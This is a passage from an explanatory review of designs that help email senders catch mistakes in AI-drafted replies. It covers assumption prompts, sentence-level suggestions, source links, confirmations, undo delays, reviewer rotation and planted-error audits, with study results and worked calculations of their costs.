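Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts on office writing tasks, which are closer to email. Participants saw the AI's plan and draft, answered a prompt, and then gave a final verdict. One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

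People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who imagined a step failing accepted them most often. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed clearly from the one that only clicked "Proceed". Users still found the failure prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt.

When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, they reported that the prompt about assumptions more than halved the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with no prompt. But the adjusted analysis contradicts the raw results. It reverses the order of all four groups and makes faulty drafts look easier to judge than sound ones. The researchers may have modelled the odds of a wrong judgement and described them as the odds of a right one, in which case the prompt helped. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence on whether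 the prompt helps or harms.

*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) applies the idea to email. Its assistant first asks the user multiple-choice questions, which should be as few as possible while covering everything the incoming message requires. It then drafts a reply that the user can edit and send. If a client asks for a date and a price, the user has to decide on both, even if they later skim the draft.

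This should help with unanswered questions, but less with things nobody asked about. The neighbour who offers to feed the cat doesn't ask about its medicine, so the assistant may not ask either. After answering several questions, the user may also feel that they have already checked the reply.

### Offering sentences instead of whole messages

A program can also suggest shorter pieces of text, so that people decide on each one separately. Fu and colleagues' participants were more selective with suggested sentences than with whole drafts. *Content-Driven Local Response* tested a phone interface that suggests sentences and keeps the incoming email in view. The researchers objected that existing apps covered the email with a pop-up while the user judged the draft, so people had to remember what they were answering.

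In the new interface, the user taps a sentence in the incoming email to open a box with six suggested responses to it, meant to include two positive, two neutral and two negative ones. The user can pick one, type an answer, or type keywords to get different suggestions. A second screen joins the answers into a message. There, the user can press "Improve" to have the AI polish the message, or write the whole reply if the user hasn't entered anything.

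In a first study, 17 people used their own phones to test an early version without the "Improve" button. They answered two simulated emails a day for five days, and half of these emails were longer than 227 words. People accepted about nine suggestions per email, nearly 80 percent of them without typing anything to refine the suggestion. They composed 30 percent of their replies wholly from suggestions and made no edits afterwards. When they edited, they more often cut or rearranged text than added information.

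Participants had no instructions about what the replies should say, so that 30 percent doesn't show that they failed to review them. The researchers suspected that some had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, so for the main experiment they added the briefings on what each reply should convey.

In that experiment, 126 people each answered three emails with the sentence interface, three with whole drafts and three by hand. They left out a key point most often with the sentence interface, a statistically significant difference from both other methods. The sentence interface also saved little time. Replies averaged 2.95 minutes with it, compared with 3.20 by hand and 2.03 with whole drafts.

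People used the "Improve" button for 76 percent of their replies in the sentence interface, so this wasn't a clean comparison of sentences and drafts. In an estimated 136 of 378 replies, they went straight to the second screen and had the AI write a draft. After accepting an improved version, they sent it unchanged 84 percent of the time.

People weren't very critical of individual sentences either. They made no edits to 92 percent of the sentences they accepted, and two-thirds came from the first pair offered. The researchers suggest that people typing by hand might as well follow the briefing, while those given a ready-made answer may accept it without checking closely. Suggestions that load automatically could make accepting them this way more tempting.

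People's input to the AI seems to have mattered more than the size of its suggestion. About half of the replies that the AI wrote without any input lacked a key point. The published percentages imply that about 17 percent of the other replies in the two AI conditions also lacked one, not far above the 13 percent of replies written by hand.

Requiring a few words of instruction before showing a draft might therefore prevent many omissions. The benefit would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, since participants chose whether to give an instruction, and someone forced to type one could enter "ok". But the requirement would take little effort for anyone who already knows what they want to say.

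Sixty-two participants preferred whole drafts, 55 preferred the sentence interface, and five preferred writing by hand. People were less likely to skip the sentence step when the incoming email was long, perhaps because answering one point at a time is more useful for long emails. A program could offer the step for long emails and omit it for short confirmations.

### Marking facts and leaving gaps

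Software can also make a whole draft easier to check by marking its dates, names and promises. The sender of a 70-word reply might then check three marked details instead of searching the paragraph for them. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, no one in a small group accepted the AI's wrong answers when a display exposed its impossible moves. An email program usually can't detect which date is wrong, but it can show where each date came from.

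Welzel and Vincent cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect AI answers, whereas clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. In email, a link beside "30 June" could open the contract at the clause that gives the end date. Gmail's "Sources" option already leads to the emails used to write a draft, but the user still has to find the relevant detail in them.

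A link to an old hotel booking would lead to a real but incorrect booking code, and the sender would have to notice the year to catch the mistake. Marks in the draft could also draw attention away from the unmarked text, including promises the software failed to recognise, and they can't highlight a missing warning. A test would therefore need to include mistakes in the unmarked text.

When software detects that a fact is missing, it can leave a gap in the draft or ask the user. Superhuman's placeholders work this way. The sender has to find a missing date before the message makes sense, whereas they can send a message with a plausible wrong date immediately. This design works only if the software detects the gap. An assistant that finds last year's booking code may insert it instead of leaving a placeholder.

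For less certain facts, the program could show the guess with a warning. Welzel and Vincent cite another study in which people relied less on incorrect answers that expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. The program would have to keep such warnings outside the message, or a careless sender would send them to the client.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

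Welzel and Vincent also propose an interface that shows people how closely their writing follows the AI's. They first ran an experiment in which 47 people wrote two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The pieces written with a suggestion were closer to the AI's text in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, but not clearly closer in overall meaning.

The influence was strongest when the AI gave a direct answer rather than an outline. But the study used direct answers only for analytical tasks and outlines only for creative ones, so the task may explain the difference. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so participants had no planted mistakes to catch.

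In the proposed interface, writers paste in any AI text they consult. Bars beside their own document rise as the document becomes more similar to that text. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and several said it made them more aware of what they were borrowing. One student tried to make the bars go down, while another took the bars as a sign that they "could rely more" on the AI. The trial didn't measure whether the interface improved anyone's writing or helped them catch errors.

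Similarity is a poor measure of review in email. One of the measures in the experiment divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words found in either. Suppose a draft contains 50 different words, and a sender corrects "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". The similarity is then

$$J = \frac{49}{51} \approx 0.96$$

Someone who sends the draft unread scores 1, which is almost the same. The measure also ignores digits, so correcting 14 June to 15 June wouldn't change the score. A display like this might help someone make a condolence letter sound like their own, but it can't show whether the funeral date is right.

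### Confirmation, delay and undo

A program can ask for confirmation after the sender taps Send. If it asks only "Send this message?", the sender can say yes without looking at the message again. A better confirmation would make the answer depend on the content. For example, it could quote a sentence that promises figures by Friday, or ask the sender to choose the meeting date from three options.

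Even a well-written confirmation may stop working if it appears every time. The right answer is nearly always yes, and tapping yes sends the message, so people could learn to tap twice instead of once. In the phone app experiment by Vance and colleagues, the odds of rejecting a risky app halved after about 26 warnings. Someone sending ten drafts a day would see that many confirmations in less than three working days. If the program asked about only one message in 20, reaching that number would take more than ten weeks.

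The comparison with phone permissions is a good reason to reserve confirmations for messages where a mistake would have serious consequences, although people may not tire of the two at the same rate. Software can easily detect a sum of money, a new recipient or an attachment. The child's ketoacidosis in Biro's simulation looked routine and would have been harder to detect.

If an app asks for confirmation on only some messages, senders might take the lack of a confirmation to mean that a message is safe. In Skitka's study, students whose automated aid failed to prompt them about an event were more likely to miss it than students who had no aid. Selective confirmation could therefore help people catch mistakes in the messages it covers but make them less careful with the rest. An experiment that looked only at the messages with confirmations would not detect that loss of care.

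A delay holds the message for a few seconds or minutes after the sender taps Send, and an undo button lets them cancel it during that time if they realize, for example, that a date is wrong. This is less annoying than a confirmation because people can carry on working. But someone who never read the draft is unlikely to catch the mistake this way, because they may not know the message mentioned a date.

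In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the 30-second wait came before the suggestion, so participants could use it to work out their own answer. After tapping Send, most people turn to the next email. A delay at that point might help more if the program showed the sender an important reply again before releasing it, but this would be another confirmation, and its effect could wear off in the same way.

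### Rotation, audits and planted errors

Organisations can also look for signs that people have stopped reviewing. For teams that check code written by AI agents, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' proposals. They also suggest a second inspection after long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed and what defects appeared later. They didn't test any of these measures.

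Rotating who reviews the drafts could work in a shared customer service inbox. A colleague new to the drafts may read them more closely, but will know less about the customers and may have learned elsewhere to approve drafts by habit. Rotation is harder for a personal mailbox, because nobody else knows what its owner has promised or which afternoon they want to keep free.

Audits of long approval runs face the problem that good drafts produce long runs too. If 2 percent of drafts are faulty and a careful sender corrects every fault but changes nothing else, the chance of sending the next *n* drafts unedited is

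$$0.98^n$$

If 2 percent of drafts need a change, a sender who reviews every draft carefully still has about a 36 percent chance of sending 50 in a row unedited. That chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until the run reaches 149 drafts, which takes about three working weeks at ten drafts a day. A sender who often changes "Dear" to "Hi" but misses wrong dates would probably never have such a run. An auditor would learn more by checking the facts in a random sample of sent messages, both edited and unedited.

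Planted errors directly test whether senders review their drafts. The software occasionally changes a detail in a draft, such as a date, and keeps a record of the original. If the sender taps Send without correcting the error, the software holds the message, points out the mistake and restores the original detail before delivery. It could also test whether senders notice omissions by removing the answer to one of the client's questions.

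Suppose a company plants 40 errors and its staff catch 20. The catch rate is 50 percent, and the usual approximation for a 95 percent interval gives

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.155$$

or roughly 35 to 65 percent. The company can conclude that many mistakes would get through, but it can't detect a small decline. If staff caught 16 of the next 40 errors, the drop to 40 percent could easily be chance. With 400 planted errors, the interval around 50 percent would narrow to about 45 to 55 percent. These calculations treat the errors as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few people received most of them.

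Testing one person takes a long time. Someone who gets ten drafts each workday, with an error planted in one of every 20, needs 16 weeks to see 40 errors. Their reviewing could get worse over that time, and a single average could hide the decline.

Planted errors might also encourage people to keep checking. In the earlier worked example, about 8 percent of careful users stopped after 179 checks without finding a mistake. If one of every 20 drafts contained a planted error, fewer than one in 1,000 of these users would go 179 checks without finding a mistake.

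Users who know that the software will stop every planted error have less reason to look for them, unless someone records how many they catch. The test may also overestimate how well people review ordinary drafts, because planting errors makes errors more common, and people tend to miss a smaller share of them when they are common. A company could reduce this problem by planting fewer errors, but it would then need longer to measure how well people review.

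The main danger is that the interception fails, in which case a hospital could send a patient a wrong dose it had planted itself. Staff may also object to secret tests of their work. The works councils in Wenker's study objected even to questions that might reveal individual performance. Telling staff about the tests in advance and reporting only group results would make the tests more acceptable, but would also give each person less reason to worry about failing one.

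### Catching more mistakes or just taking longer

The designs with experimental evidence compare as follows:

| Design | Effect on mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before seeing the AI's suggestion | More right answers when the AI was wrong, in a food task | More complex to use, and less benefit from correct suggestions |
| Looking for assumptions in the AI's plan | No clear gain over having no prompt | No clear increase in mental effort |
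| Suggested sentences with the email in view | More missing points than with whole drafts | Almost as slow as writing by hand |
| Giving the AI some input before it writes | Far fewer missing points, but users chose whether to do it | A few words or taps |
| Display of similarity to the AI's text | Not measured | Another display to watch while writing |

Only the first design raised something like a catch rate in a randomised comparison with people who got no prompt, but that comparison used pictures of meals. People took almost a minute longer per reply with the sentence interface than with whole drafts and left out more, so extra time evidently doesn't guarantee better review.

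Even a design that works may take more time than it saves. If a prompt adds *t* seconds to every draft, a share *f* of drafts is faulty, and the prompt raises the catch rate by *d*, then the time spent for each additional mistake caught is

$$\frac{t}{f\,d}$$

Suppose a 10-second prompt raised the catch rate in email by 19 points, matching the gain in right answers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If 2 percent of drafts were faulty, senders would spend about 44 minutes on prompts for each additional mistake caught, more than the 30 minutes a mistake wasted in the earlier example. A 30-second wait with the same gain would take more than two hours per catch.

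If the program shows the 10-second prompt only for a group of messages in which 10 percent of drafts are faulty, the time spent on prompts falls to about 9 minutes per mistake caught. The prompt is then worth having even for mistakes that waste 15 minutes. For a wrong dose, it would be worth having even at 44 minutes per mistake caught.
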